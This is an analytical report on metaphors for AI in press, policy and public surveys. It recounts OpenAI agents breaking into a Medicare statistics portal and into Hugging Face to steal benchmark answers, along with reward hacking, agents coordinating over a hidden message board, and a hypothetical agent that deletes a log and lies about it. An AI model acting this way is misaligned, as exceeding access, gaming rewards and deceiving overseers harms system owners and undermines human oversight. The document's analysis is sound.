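People also see agents almost everywhere. Freire and colleagues recall the Heider-Simmel experiment, in which people watched simple geometric shapes move around and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Grammar may add to the effect. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something. Because people see agents so easily, their impression that a program is an agent is poor evidence that it is one. A log of the program trying one route, failing and trying another is better evidence, at least in the limited technical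 sense of the word.

The agent metaphor is most useful for understanding delegation, and the typical harm it implies is misalignment. Someone who gives an assistant a task cannot list every forbidden way of doing it. A human assistant fills the gaps with common sense and a fear of being fired. Someone who delegates to a software agent has to supply substitutes: limited permissions, a record of every action, human approval for steps that are hard to undo, and a way to stop the system.

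The agent metaphor conceals the human decision to deploy the system. The Lowy Institute article claims that a model hacked a government's servers "of its own volition", and that a hostile action may now be "divorced from a corresponding human decision". Even if nobody decided on that particular action, people decided what the agent could connect to, which safeguards it would have and how closely anyone would watch it. A regulator can investigate each of those decisions.

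### Companion

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that often turned its users' statements into questions. Some users credited it with understanding and empathy, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Today companies sell companionship. Replika, for example, has advertised its chatbot as "the AI companion who cares". These companies have a commercial reason to do so, since a customer who is fond of a chatbot is likely to keep paying for it.

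"Agent" and "companion" both compare a language model to a person, but they ascribe different qualities to it. Freire and colleagues explain that psychologists separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes feeling and pain. An agent needs only agency, while people expect a companion to be capable of experience too, and to care about them.

The companion metaphor draws attention to harms that the other metaphors miss. A chatbot could give accurate answers, obey every instruction and never touch anyone else's computer, yet leave a lonely teenager more isolated. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users grieved as if a partner's personality had changed overnight. The same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally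 vulnerable people. The metaphor suggests age limits, protection against manipulation and help for users in a crisis, and some US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. It also makes the company responsible, because people would not expect a child to manage the risks of a friendship that a company designed.

A notice that a chatbot is a machine may not stop people from treating it as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues argue that people may respond to a fluent system this way even when they know it has no mind. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Their article reviews other people's research and does not test how well such notices work.

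The companion metaphor obscures the role of the company that runs the chatbot. A friend can keep a secret, but the company may store the conversation, and it can alter the chatbot or shut it down. The metaphor also hardly applies to the many systems that nobody uses for companionship, such as a program that processes invoices overnight.

### The Medicare portal breach under six descriptions

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public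 and non-public data from the Medicare statistics website.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The team explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records or personal information.

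Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that its code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The agent may only have gone where the site sent it, and the files it "wrote" may have been charts that the portal created automatically. OpenAI's email is evidence against the most innocent version of this account, because making a server carry out instructions and creating a test file is more than reading an open page. Services Australia also confirmed that the vulnerability was real. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a badly configured entrance could have let the agent reach that vulnerability.

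With these facts held fixed, each metaphor suggests a different cause, a different person to blame and a different remedy.

If we see the model as a **parrot**, we look first at its training text. The web has many explanations of how to break into servers, and the model may have reproduced one. On this view, the developer is responsible because it chose the text, and it should document that text and remove instructions for attacks. The metaphor doesn't explain very well why the agent moved on to a second government site after failing at the first.

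Calling the agent a bullshitter casts suspicion on what its training rewarded. If training rewarded an impressive report on medical spending more than an admission that the figures were not public, it would have favoured persistence. The developer is again responsible, but the remedy is to reward models for admitting failure. Dana McKay of RMIT University made a related criticism in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), saying it is "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned, because they are programmed to overcome obstacles. The metaphor otherwise fits poorly, since the break-in would have been unauthorised even if every figure in the agent's report had been correct.

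**Oracle.** In the everyday sense of "oracle", the mistake was asking for an answer without asking how the system would get it. The people who requested the research should have required a source for every figure. In Bostrom's sense, the mistake was letting a question-answering system send anything to an outside server. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed the corresponding remedy of disconnecting the computer from the internet.

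Under the tool metaphor, OpenAI operated a powerful program carelessly. The metaphor usually protects developers by moving responsibility to the user, but here OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it could not pass the blame on. If a customer had typed the same request into a public product, the metaphor would have made the customer responsible. Walsh wants Australia to prosecute the company. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, compared the system to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

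**Agent.** In this framing, the system was given a legitimate goal and chose an illegitimate means. OpenAI described the incident in roughly these terms, saying that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepted that the access was unauthorised and apologised for both the access and its handling of the aftermath. The remedies are narrower permissions, closer monitoring and prompt incident reports. It is less clear who is to blame under this metaphor. It may be whoever delegated the task, but a reader who takes "of its own volition" literally might conclude that no human was at fault.

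**Companion.** This metaphor adds almost nothing to an understanding of the breach, which happened during internal training and evaluation. There is no sign that anyone's attachment to the agent played a part. The metaphor would apply if OpenAI's staff had come to trust a friendly assistant and stopped supervising it, in which case the designers should make it less friendly.

The main legal difficulty, proving intent or knowledge, would remain whichever metaphor was chosen. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. To prove an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data, a prosecutor would have to attribute any required intention or knowledge to the person or company that deployed the agent, which would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Calling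 the system a tool does not solve this problem, because OpenAI's staff did not intend to break into the portal. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that, as of November 2026, it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

The Australian government's response combines the metaphors. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This wording describes the model as an agent, but the company is responsible, much as it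 would be for a dangerous machine. The offence would deal with Hattie's problem because liability would depend on the company's precautions instead of its intentions.

Others see less need for new law. In an interview with Marcus (2026), published as *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to treating repeated evidence of lawbreaking as beyond the reach of existing law. She thinks investigators should look into AI companies before the evidence is complete, as they do after a car crash or a report of a harmful product. This is sensible advice about when to investigate, but it leaves open how a prosecutor would then prove intent.

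The usual argument over whether a model is a "tool" or an "agent" leaves out a third possibility, that it acts on its own and its owner is still responsible. Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that a rogue model is a little like a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and is responsible for the missing lock. In common-law countries, the owner would often be liable even with a good lock, because keepers of dangerous wild animals generally have to pay for the harm the animals do. The tiger comparison could therefore support a stricter rule than the one Nelson drew from it.

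The table compares the general implications of the six metaphors. Its entries are analysis, not measured effects on readers, judges or legislators.

| Metaphor | Main harm noticed | Party held responsible | Rule suggested | What the metaphor overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | Bias and private details repeated from the training text; readers who see meaning that isn't there | Developer | Document and select training data | Abilities that go beyond the training text; harmful actions |
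| Bullshitter | Plausible falsehoods | Developer who chose the rewards; deployer who offers the answers | Reasonable care for accuracy | Harm that involves no false statement, such as a break-in |
| Oracle | Wrong answers that people act on | Supplier of the answer; professional who relies on it | Accuracy tests, sources and human checks | The people who wrote the training text; systems that act |
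| Tool | Misuse and defects | User; maker if the product is defective | Punish misuse; set product-safety standards | Developers' design choices; harm that nobody intended |
| Agent | Misalignment and badly supervised delegation | Whoever delegated the task, or in some accounts the system itself | Limited permissions, monitoring and incident reports | Human decisions about access and safeguards; the system's inability to pay |
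| Companion | Dependence, manipulation and harm to minors | Company that offers the companion | Age limits, disclosure and help in a crisis | The company's control of the relationship; systems that nobody talks to for company |

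## How the press describes language models

Few researchers have counted how often the press uses metaphors for language models. The best counts measure wording that describes the models as human-like in general, so they don't show how often newspapers call a chatbot a parrot, an oracle or a tool.

### What researchers have counted

The largest count is in *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, by Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues. They searched the News on the Web corpus, which contains more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries, for mental verbs, such as "know" and "need", with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject. Such pairings were rare. The most common mental verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 examples, and the most common with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32. Some of these hardly count as human-like, since "AI needs large amounts of data" is much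 like "the car needs petrol". But a search for mental verbs misses nouns such as "swarm" and phrases such as "went rogue", so it probably understates how often journalists describe AI in human terms.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2025) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles. The articles came from the most visited free English-language news sites and covered the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers used the verbs in each sentence to identify the roles AI was given. In "AI threatens jobs", for example, AI is the threat. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The researchers also noticed changes in the kinds of threat and the human qualities that journalists attributed to AI, though they based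 this on a closer reading rather than on the counts. Their sample ends in spring 2023, before AI agents were common.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) developed AnthroScore, an automatic measure of wording that makes technology sound human. They found more of this wording in the headlines of news articles than in the scientific papers those articles cited.

None of these studies compares coverage of misuse with coverage of misalignment. This is a serious gap because reports of misuse have a human subject ("criminals used a chatbot to write the emails"), while reports of misalignment usually have the system as the subject ("the agent broke into the server"). If incidents of misalignment become more frequent, researchers will find more wording that makes systems sound human, even if journalists haven't changed their habits. A good study would have to compare articles about the same kind of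 event.

*Metaphors for AI* reports that smaller studies have found journalists describing AI as a human being, an animal or a natural force, and its development as a war, a race or a dance. But the survey found no academic analysis of the metaphors used in discussions of AI safety, such as "guardrails". The science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe has shown why such analysis would be useful. Responding to a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path, he asked, "If we're on a dangerous path, will guardrails help?" The headline's metaphor presupposes that we will continue on the same path, though a different one might be better.

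### The Narrative Frames method

Studies of metaphor are hard to compare because each team tends to invent its own categories. One calls a metaphor "conflict", another "war" and a third "battle", though all three mean much the same thing. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a common list of 49 frames, made up of 22 main categories and 27 subdivisions, such as JOURNEY/RACE. Stone took 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that grew out of Lakoff and Johnson's work, split each into its two parts, and grouped the familiar parts by theme. (Stone's method section calls the familiar part the "target", but the usual term is "source".) "War", "battlefield" and "invading a territory" all went into the WAR frame. Stone then checked the draft list against 82 studies of political language published between 1980 and 2023, adding and merging categories.

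When a metaphor fits two frames, the coder chooses the frame that matches its most prominent part. "The future of a nation is the path of a boat" could be about transport, but Stone coded it as JOURNEY because it emphasises movement and direction. Frames can also blend, as WAR and RACE do in "arms race". The coder then asks what problem the frame highlights, what caused it, who is morally at fault and what should be done.

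Stone gives sample phrases but doesn't code a body of news, so this section applies Stone's method to a real headline. In August 2026, Newsday ran a Bloomberg column titled "AI's original sin is written into its training" (Olson, 2026). The column is about models that lie to people even though developers train them not to.

- Frame: MYTHICAL/JUDEOCHRISTIAN, because "original sin" is the most salient phrase. "Written" might add PERFORMANCE/WRITING as a weaker second frame.
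- Problem and cause: the model has a deep fault, and it acquired the fault in training.
- Moral judgement: the model is sinful, but in Christian doctrine people inherit original sin rather than choosing it. Since developers do the training, the blame could easily fall on them.
- Remedy: small corrections won't work, because nobody gets rid of original sin by following a few more rules.

Another coder might reasonably object to the third point and say that "AI's sin" blames the AI. Stone hasn't tested whether independent coders agree, and lists this as future work. The method also risks counting too much. One of Stone's examples of the WAR frame is "Deploying AI Safety", but software companies routinely use "deploy" with no military meaning, so a coder who followed that example would find the WAR frame in a large share of all technology news. The list also has no frame simply for a person,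 which is awkward because so much of the argument is about treating a program as a person.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most public dispute about such wording followed the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the agents were trying to get the answers to a benchmark, a standard test that OpenAI was using to evaluate them. The break-in was the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

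OpenAI's later timeline started on 7 May 2026 with a training run for an experimental model. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that the company mentioned training and a "reward signal", and suspected that this was central to what went wrong. Cheating on an ordinary test gives a system a score it doesn't deserve, but unnoticed cheating during training can also make the system cheat more often, because the reward reinforces the behaviour that earned it.

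Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reported that the agents also built a kind of message board to communicate with one another. Andy Hall, an Anthropic researcher, put the number of messages above 70,000. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that agents often wanted to help their "peers" or improve the "swarm" even when this did nothing for their own task. Cotra found the incident far more severe than expected.

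On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account in what he called plain English. He described three successive AI "civilizations" that arose over three months, each from the ashes of the last, and named two important agents Philip and Alexander after the Macedonian kings. Hurley (2026) notes in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that the agents in Patel's account "felt" time pass and became giddy with excitement, and that some sacrificed themselves.

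The next day Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that OpenAI needed much better containment. But in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he objects that the language could distract people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, and could lead some of them to conclude that the programs are conscious and deserve legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini made the first point more bluntly, writing that the agents did not want to escape or to sacrifice themselves, and that people should look instead at the race between laboratories, in which security gets in the way of better models.

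Patel answered in an addendum that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilization if it did what the agents had done. More than a thousand of them had formed a secret channel, organised hierarchies and pursued shared goals. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention when "a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Most of this argument is about what to call the events, not about what happened. Readers can check some of Patel's words against a log. For example, "sacrifice" fairly describes a step that lowers an agent's own score and raises the others', but such a step doesn't show that the agent gave up something it valued. The only support for "giddy" is the style of the messages. Patel also points out that the agents called themselves a "collective", but this is weak evidence, because a model that learned to write from human text will use human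 words for a group whatever is going on inside it. The coordination itself is better evidence, though calling it a "civilization" mostly just makes it sound grander.

Seth's and Catalini's worry about responsibility is reasonable, but human-like wording excuses OpenAI only when the writer leaves the company out. Platformer called the same event "OpenAI's cyberattack", which identifies the company as the attacker. A Fortune (2026) article agreed that the public should hold OpenAI accountable but defended Patel's language because it helped non-experts understand an attack that ought to worry them.

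People's employers didn't reliably predict whether they favored describing AI in human terms. Google DeepMind employs philosophers on both sides, despite a popular theory that Google's staff see AI as a normal technology while Anthropic's treat it as a person. Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked safety researchers to stop using words like "suicide" for agents, while Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism". At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the technology a tool, while a researcher known as roon thought that imagining "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

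### Weatherby's argument about policy

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby (2026) criticized anthropomorphic descriptions of AI in a New York Times opinion piece on 1 October, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*. Weatherby allows that some anthropomorphism is harmless. People say that a dog loves them without imagining human love, and they call a chatbot "you" without thinking it alive. Weatherby argues that the harmful kind starts in AI research, spreads to headlines and policy recommendations, and feeds a panic about out-of-control AI. In Weatherby's view, people can't regulate the technology rationally while they talk about it this way.

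Weatherby's main example comes from Anthropic. Its researchers compared a model that learns to cheat with Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to act that way. They believed that a model trained to cheat in one area comes to see itself as a wrongdoer and misbehaves more widely. Weatherby asks why experts talk about computer programs as if they had souls.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht had made a more general version of the criticism in June, in *Reify This* (2026). They accused researchers who try to explain how neural networks work of reification, or treating an abstraction or a statistical pattern as if it were a concrete thing. On this view, researchers have labelled a pattern in the model's outputs "the model's identity as a wrongdoer" and then mistaken that label for a cause.

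The Edmund example is a poor choice, though, because the comparison led to a prediction that Anthropic could test. If the model misbehaves widely because it has learned that it is a cheat, then telling it during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting should prevent the wider misbehaviour, even if the cheating continues. This mostly worked in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. Weatherby could reply that a statistical explanation works equally well, since characters who break rules in one part of a story tend to break them in other parts, and the model has learned the pattern. That may well be right, but the hazard would remain, and the human comparison helped researchers find a remedy for it.

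Weatherby claims that researchers' language changes headlines, that headlines change what people fear, and that this fear changes regulation. The first link is plausible, given how quickly news coverage picked up "civilization" from Patel's essay. But Weatherby acknowledges that policymakers had another reason to be alarmed in autumn 2026, which is that the models keep doing things that might otherwise count as crimes. Showing that the language distorted policy would require separating its effect from that of the incidents.

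### Bender and Inie's substitutes

Other critics have tried to supply alternative wording. Emily Bender, one of the researchers behind "stochastic parrots", and Nanna Inie have sorted wording that makes systems sound human into categories, some of which are in the table. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe what people build or use a system for, to present people as the ones who act, and to avoid grand metaphors about thinking.

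| Category | Human-like wording | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and its products | Artificial intelligence; hallucination; goal | Probabilistic automation; undesirable output; success condition |
| Emotion | ChatGPT "struggles"; a user "coaxes" it | None, because computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | Answer; chatbot | Output; conversation simulator |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students; AI agent | The students used ChatGPT; probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
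| Human roles | Tutor; co-creator | Words for a tool or product and what it does |
| Names and pronouns | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |

Applied to two sentences of the kind that appear in the press, the advice has mixed results.

The sentence "ChatGPT struggled with my question and hallucinated a court case" could be rewritten as "I entered a question into ChatGPT, and the output named a court case that does not exist." The rewritten version is better because it identifies the exact error and is hardly longer. Bender and Inie's direct replacement for "hallucination", "undesirable output", would not identify the error, because it could also describe a rude reply.

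The second sentence is harder to rewrite: "The AI agent wanted a high score, so it hacked Hugging Face and stole the answers." Following their advice, a reporter might write "OpenAI ran software whose success condition was a high score, and used it to copy answers from Hugging Face's servers without permission." This version improves on the original by naming OpenAI and by using "success condition", which makes clear that people chose what to reward. But it also suggests that OpenAI's staff planned the theft, which none of the accounts above supports. The agents found the way in, so attributing every action to people presents a case of misalignment as a case of misuse.

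Bender and Inie admit that their phrases can be clumsy, but say they are partly meant to make people slow down and think about what a system does. Their replacement for "agent", "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", is less neutral. They like it partly because its initials sound disgusting, so a journalist who adopted it would be replacing one loaded term with another.

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, posted on 23 September 2026 that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and that writers should avoid language that gives them human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make such confident metaphysical claims. Shevlin noted that an AP film review had described a fictional robot as mourning and loving, and argued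 that people often use mental words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs clearly think, because any definition of thinking that excludes a system able to solve famous mathematical problems on its own must be wrong.

All three work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them. The AP's mistake was to put four verbs in one list. No one has good evidence that a language model feels anything, but observers can test whether it "wants" something in the thin sense of adjusting its actions until a result comes about.

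### The case for words like "goal" and "deceive"

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the programmer Sean Goedecke (2026) makes a practical case for human-like language by comparing it with the way people talk about companies. An analyst who says that Amazon "wants" a market and "is afraid of" a rival can predict what it will do, even though Amazon has no feelings. Someone who thinks of OpenAI's agents as roughly human-like would expect them to divide up work, form a hierarchy and help the group, while someone who thinks of them as ordinary computer programs needs a new explanation for each behavior.

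This is partly persuasive, but Goedecke's list of successes also includes agents that argued and refused to cooperate. If human-likeness explains both cooperation and refusal, it can't be used to predict either. A fairer test would give two groups descriptions of the same agent, one in terms of its goals and the other in terms of its training and rewards, and ask both groups to predict what it does next.

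The comparison can also make people less careful. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, which assumes that the system is human in every respect. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths for a test, but a person who takes the strong view might assume they wouldn't, because no human would do that for a stupid test. "Agents will pursue a high score by any route the system leaves open" describes agents as having a goal, but it is a better guide to their behaviour than asking what a sensible colleague would do.

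Avoiding human language altogether can also hide risks from readers. Suppose an agent deletes a log and then tells its supervisor that the log never existed. "The system produced an inaccurate output" is true, but it would be equally true if the agent had looked in the wrong folder. A better search would fix the wrong-folder error, while hiding a deletion calls for monitoring that the agent can't reach. Readers who never learn that the false statement hid something have no reason to ask for that monitoring. Clark uses human language to convey a risk, writing that the agents' "kind of selflessness" makes them a scary foe. Agents that will give up their own score for the group are harder to stop, whether or not they have inner lives.

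A journalist can report the agents' goal and the company's failure without writing about civilizations or describing anyone as giddy. The journalist could write, "While OpenAI was training a new model, its agents broke into Hugging Face to get answers that would raise their scores, and the company's researchers failed to catch them in time."

### Readers

The critics predict different effects of human-like wording on the public. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece for the newspaper trade, warns that it can exaggerate the threat. Seth and Catalini fear that it lets the company avoid blame. A reader could be affected in both ways or neither, and counting words in articles can't show which.

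Gizmodo, Semafor and Fortune all printed "civilization" within days of Patel's essay, but mostly to discuss whether he should have used it, so counting the articles that contain the word would overstate how many journalists adopted it. Audience figures don't help much in measuring adoption either. Seth's criticism had 1.3 million views on X, but a view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and some people who read it will have first seen Patel's metaphor there.

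Even if researchers found that public fear rose after human-like wording became more common, the incidents being reported would still be a more likely explanation than the wording. A break-in gives journalists a reason to write about agents and readers a reason to worry. Only an experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the incidents.

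## Surveys of the metaphors the public uses

Surveys can show which metaphors people would choose themselves, not just which ones they may have read in newspapers. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants gave the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like...". After discarding unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

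### Twenty clusters, with no parrot and no bullshitter

A program converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and sorted similar answers into 50 clusters. The researchers then merged these by hand into 20. For example, the "synthesizer" cluster included answers about stringing ideas together and about a chef combining ingredients. About one answer in ten didn't fit any of the 20.

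The most common metaphors for AI were "tool" and "brain", with 10% each, followed by "search engine" (9%), "assistant" (8%), "robot" (8%) and "computer" (7%). The "genie" cluster, which also included wizards and fortune-tellers, made up 4%, and "friend" made up 2%. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

Neither "parrot" nor "bullshitter" formed a cluster, although some participants expressed similar ideas. One called AI a mimic that has learned which words go together and compared it to a cargo cult, whose members build imitation planes and runways without knowing how real ones work. Another compared it to an uncle who is right half the time. The word "parrot" appears in the animal cluster, where one participant wrote that humans and AI are "just different breeds of parrots", but Bender and colleagues meant something different by the word. The two metaphors that academics have argued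 over most are therefore rare in the public's own answers. They might still persuade readers, since people can find a comparison convincing without having thought of it themselves.

The table matches the six metaphors discussed earlier with the nearest clusters. The matches are a judgement, and some are loose.

| Metaphor | Nearest cluster | Share of answers | Change over the study |
|---|---|---|---|
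| Parrot | Mirror, which includes mimics | 4% | Fell |
| Bullshitter | None | – | – |
| Oracle | Genie or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear trend |
| Oracle | God | 1% | Rose |
| Tool | Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Agent | Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Companion | Friend | 2% | Rose |

Some of the answers are barely metaphors. One participant wrote that AI is like a search engine "because that's all it actually is". *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) used a stricter rule that excluded definitions such as "ChatGPT is technology". That rule would remove many of the "computer" and "search engine" answers and increase the other clusters' shares. The 2026 study also asked about ChatGPT by name and ended up with 184 metaphors. Naming ChatGPT is better for studying views of language models, because a person asked about "AI" may think of the Terminator,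 as some of Cheng's participants did.

Cheng and colleagues' sample was younger and better educated than American adults overall, although they describe it as nationally representative. In nearly every month, fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with fewer than four in ten nationally. The shares above therefore best describe fairly young, well-educated internet users.

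### How AnthroScore works

To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the team used AnthroScore, the measure that Cheng had earlier applied to headlines and scientific papers. It relies on RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The researchers hide the word "AI" in a sentence and compare the probability that the model fills the gap with "he" or "she" with the probability that it chooses "it":

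A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

Hiding the first word of "AI is a teacher" leaves "___ is a teacher". Suppose, for illustration, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.40, "she" 0.35 and "it" 0.05. The human pronouns together are 15 times as likely as "it", so the score, which is the natural logarithm of this ratio, is about 2.7. For "AI is a calculator", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1 to 30 and a score of about −3.4. A score of zero means that the human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. Cheng and colleagues counted every metaphor with a score above zero as human-like and reported the percentage of such metaphors.

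AnthroScore is based on the noun a person picked, which may reveal little about what the person believes. Someone who calls AI a bad teacher and someone who calls it a wonderful one would probably both get a human-like score. "Librarian" would probably score as human-like and "library" would not, although both can make the same point about stored knowledge.

The team scored warmth and competence differently, by checking whether a metaphor was closer in meaning to words that people link with warmth or with coldness, and likewise for competence. The scores run from −1 to 1. This method makes some strange mistakes. The researchers' own examples of metaphors with positive warmth include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief". Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but the averages would be wrong if the mistakes tended to go in one direction.

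### More human, warmer and less competent

Over the study, the measure of human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a rise in warmth from 0.10 to 0.14 would be a 40% increase. The metaphors "teacher", "friend", "assistant", "god", "child" and "robot" became more common, while "computer", "search engine", "synthesizer" and "mirror" became less common.

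The metaphors people used for AI implied less competence over time, even though the models were improving. The most likely explanation is that people began using different metaphors. "Computer" and "search engine" score high on competence and "friend" scores in the middle, so the average falls when people switch from either of the first two to "friend", even if nobody has lost confidence in the technology.

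Part of the rise in human-likeness may also come from a change in who took part. The researchers recruited about a thousand people each month. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the share of men fell from 50% to 41%, and the share of white participants fell from 74% to 56%. Women and non-white participants chose more human-like metaphors, so the average would have risen even if each group's choices had stayed the same. Calculating the trend separately for each group would show how much of the rise remains.

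### Do metaphors predict trust?

After giving their metaphor, participants answered questions about whether AI is accurate, safe and good for most people, and the researchers combined these answers into a trust score. Participants also said how willing they were to rely on AI, give it their data and share their feelings with it. The researchers then built a statistical model in three steps to see how much each set of facts helped predict the answers.

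The first statistical model included age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and how much AI each person used. The second added the 20 metaphor clusters, and the third added the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence. The researchers calculated each model's explained variance, which is the share of the differences between people that the model accounts for.

| Information in the model | Variance explained in trust | Variance explained in willingness to adopt AI |
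|---|---|---|
| Demographics, month and AI use | 12% | 10% |
| The above and the metaphor clusters | 15% | 13% |
| The above and the three scores | 21% | 18% |

Knowing which cluster a person's metaphor belonged to explained another 3 percentage points of the differences in trust and 2 of the differences in adoption. (The table seems to show 3 for adoption because of rounding.) The three scores added another 6 and 5 points. Since the researchers calculated those scores from the same sentences, the metaphors contributed about 9 and 8 points in total. Cheng and colleagues describe this as explaining 75% and 80% more than demographics and AI use alone. Those percentages are correct, but they make the contribution sound much larger than it is, because the full model leaves 79% of the differences in trust unexplained.

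People who chose "thief" scored about 0.6 points lower on the five-point trust scale than otherwise similar people, the strongest link of any metaphor cluster. "Brain" and "god" were associated with slightly higher trust. "Tool" made no difference once the model included the other variables, which counts against the view that the word makes people either more relaxed or more careful.

These findings do not show that metaphors cause trust. People may have chosen a metaphor to suit an opinion they already held, or a third factor, such as a chatbot's help with a tax problem, could have produced both answers. The questions also overlap, since calling AI a fairy godmother means nearly the same thing as agreeing that "AI will have a positive effect on most people." And because the metaphor question came first, people may have adjusted their later answers to match their metaphor.

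The researchers accept that their data can't support causal conclusions, but they advise designers to choose metaphors carefully because these may affect users' behaviour. Testing for such effects requires experiments such as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which randomly assigned people to messages that presented language models as companions, tools or machines.

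In the survey, women chose more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, which gives designers reason to doubt that human-like metaphors bring trust. The link may also vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) studied 1,100 people in ten countries, including Nigeria, Japan and Brazil, and found that a more human-like design made people see the system as more human, but its effects on engagement and trust differed. However, that study varied how a chatbot behaved, not which metaphor people heard.

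### Britain: brains and machines, journeys and races

In a newer British study, *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) applied the Narrative Frames list to answers from a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, carried out in November and December 2025. Participants imagined explaining AI to a friend who knew little about it. Stone runs Diffusion, which published the study, and writes that philanthropy paid for it and that no funder influenced its content. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* website names the Minderoo Foundation as a partner. The report advises politicians and campaigners on how to win support for stronger regulation and recommends a "villain" for their messages, so it isn't a neutral academic paper.

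Stone compared the public's answers with 465 metaphors from what the report calls elites. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the online edition, gives these figures:

| Frame | Example from the public, or meaning | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | "Computers trying to be human" | 23.8% | 5% |
| Machine | Autocorrect on a larger scale | 21.9% | 8% |
| Mythical | "You're playing with fire. Terminator." | 10.8% | Not given |
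| Inauthentic | "Unreal imitations of everything!" | 8.2% | Not given |
| Power and hierarchy | A "junior helper" | 7.5% | 0% |
| Journey | AI as a road to travel | 2.3% | About 19% |
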